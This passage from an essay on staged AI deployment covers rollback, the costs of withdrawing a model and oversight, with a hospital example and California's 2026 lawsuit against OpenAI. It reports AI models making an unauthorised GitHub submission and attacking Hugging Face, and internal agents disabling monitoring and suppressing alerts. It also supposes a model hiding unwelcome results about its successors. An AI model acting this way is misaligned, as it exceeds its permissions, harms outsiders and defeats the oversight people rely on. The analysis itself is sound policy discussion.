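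The hospital should therefore test the rollback before needing it, and again after changing the surrounding software. It also has to make sure the developer will keep the old model available. If both versions have the fault, the hospital needs a way to work without either.

#### What sudden withdrawal costs

Switching a system off can be less safe than leaving it on. The hospital's doctors omit allergies twice as often without the assistant, so considering only allergies, patients are better off with it until its omission rate doubles.

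Late letters can also hurt people. Suppose doctors take 3 minutes to check the assistant's draft and 15 minutes to write a letter from scratch. At 1,000 letters a week, they spend 50 hours checking drafts. Without the assistant they would need 250 hours. If the hospital can find only 100 extra hours, for a total of 150, its doctors will write 600 letters and 400 will be late. Some family doctors will then continue a prescription that the hospital has changed.

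The hospital can prepare for a withdrawal by deciding which letters to write first, such as those for patients whose medicines have changed. It can also have each doctor write an occasional letter unaided, so that they remember how. This matters even if the developer is careful, because a government order or a security breach can make a model unavailable without warning.

For planned changes, the developer should give notice, explain what will differ and name the replacement version. In an emergency, it may have to act first and explain afterwards. Notice also matters for people who rely emotionally on a chatbot, since they may find a sudden change distressing. Their distress is a good reason to provide support, but it doesn't justify leaving a harmful version in place for months.

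#### What a rollback can't undo

Withdrawing a model doesn't reverse what it has already done. OpenAI quickly closed the long-horizon model's unauthorised submission to GitHub, but other participants in the benchmark had seen it and used the method. OpenAI lists six later record submissions that cite it. The result was harmless, and perhaps useful, but closing the page would have been just as ineffective if the model had posted a password or a patient's record.

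A reversal plan must therefore list what the system changed outside itself. The hospital's plan would list every letter the assistant sent during the affected period and name someone responsible for correcting them. Switching off the assistant takes a minute, but finding and correcting several thousand letters could take weeks.

### Does staged release make people safer?

Supporters of staged deployment argue that some hazards appear only in use, so it is better to find them with a small group of users. For example, limited use of OpenAI's long-horizon model revealed failures that the company could address before expanding access. The company argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do.

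OpenAI has also made a broader argument for releasing AI widely. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an essay by Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who want power to be "broadly distributed" so that more people can help society withstand and recover from harm from AI. They compare this with cars, which better roads, seat belts and traffic laws made safer without stopping people from driving.

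The comparison with seat belts works for harms that are limited and visible, because society can learn from each one. But many people died before seat belts were common, and critics worry about a similar delay with AI. An AI-assisted pandemic would leave far less chance to learn. The argument for broad access therefore doesn't remove the need for a release gate, and it applies better to a writing assistant than to a model that can attack computer networks.

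#### Experiments on the public

One objection to staged release is that people never agreed to take part in a trial. An employee testing a model knows that it may fail, but a patient may not know that a model drafted the letter about their medicines. A smaller first stage puts fewer people at risk, but they still haven't consented.

One objection to a staged release is that it exposes people to risks they didn't choose. A hospital testing an AI assistant that drafts letters can tell patients about it and offer them letters written entirely by doctors. This is harder with a public chatbot, because its answers also affect people who have never used it. The objection is weaker if the hospital's existing letters contain more errors than the assistant's, because refusing to try the assistant then also exposes patients to a risk they didn't choose.

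#### Danger from internal stages

Internal stages can harm outsiders who don't know about the trial, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Transformer describes other ways this could happen. Researchers often test versions of a model that lack the public version's safeguards, and an employee or intruder could misuse one. A model that helps write research code could also alter the experiments on its successors, perhaps by hiding inconvenient results. Transformer's account doesn't show how likely these harms are.

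The law does little to check internal decisions. California's SB 53 requires reports on internal use, but companies file them privately. An early version of the bill would have made them public. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told Transformer that the state laws set no minimum standard for the safety practices themselves. Mackenzie Arnold, another critic, thought that even the Hugging Face break-in would probably not have been a reportable incident.

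This objection is a strong argument against treating internal use as the safe first step, but a weaker one against staged deployment in general, because a developer that skipped the stages would give the same untested model to everyone. The better response is to add a gate before internal use as well, which would require evidence about containment and about possible harm to people outside the company.

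#### Companies judging themselves

A company that judges the safety of its own model loses money if it decides the model is unsafe. Barez wants independent oversight of such decisions. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield argues that governments should set enforceable boundaries, because voluntary talk of slowing down has changed little.

OpenAI has made decisions that went against its commercial interests. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and an employee known as Roon observed that it had taken down the long-horizon model, "a well loved system", giving up faster internal work. These decisions are evidence that the company's reviews can stop a model. But outsiders hear mostly about the cases a company chooses to disclose, so they can't calculate how often its reviewers had doubts and approved the model anyway.

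The outside assessors who began work at OpenAI in November may help fill this gap. ITPro reports that OpenAI linked their work to its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. But even with the employee-level access Altman promised, an assessor can only report a bad decision. Stopping a release would require a regulator, a court or a board willing to overrule the company's executives.

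### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* describes it as the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks by OpenAI's models. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. He calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment, and says it was one of 80 known incidents.

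California claims that OpenAI violated the state's consumer protection law and created a public nuisance, here meaning a risk to public safety. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), which carried the Associated Press report, says Bonta wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones.

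Bonta also says OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This allegation is directly relevant to stage gates because OpenAI relies on monitoring as one of its protections when it moves a model from research to internal use.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said that since the incident OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. He added that it would continue to work with the attorney general's office. The court has not ruled on the allegations. If the case goes to trial, a judge may have to consider what a developer should have known before allowing a test to begin,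 and the company's internal records of hazards and reviews would be important evidence.
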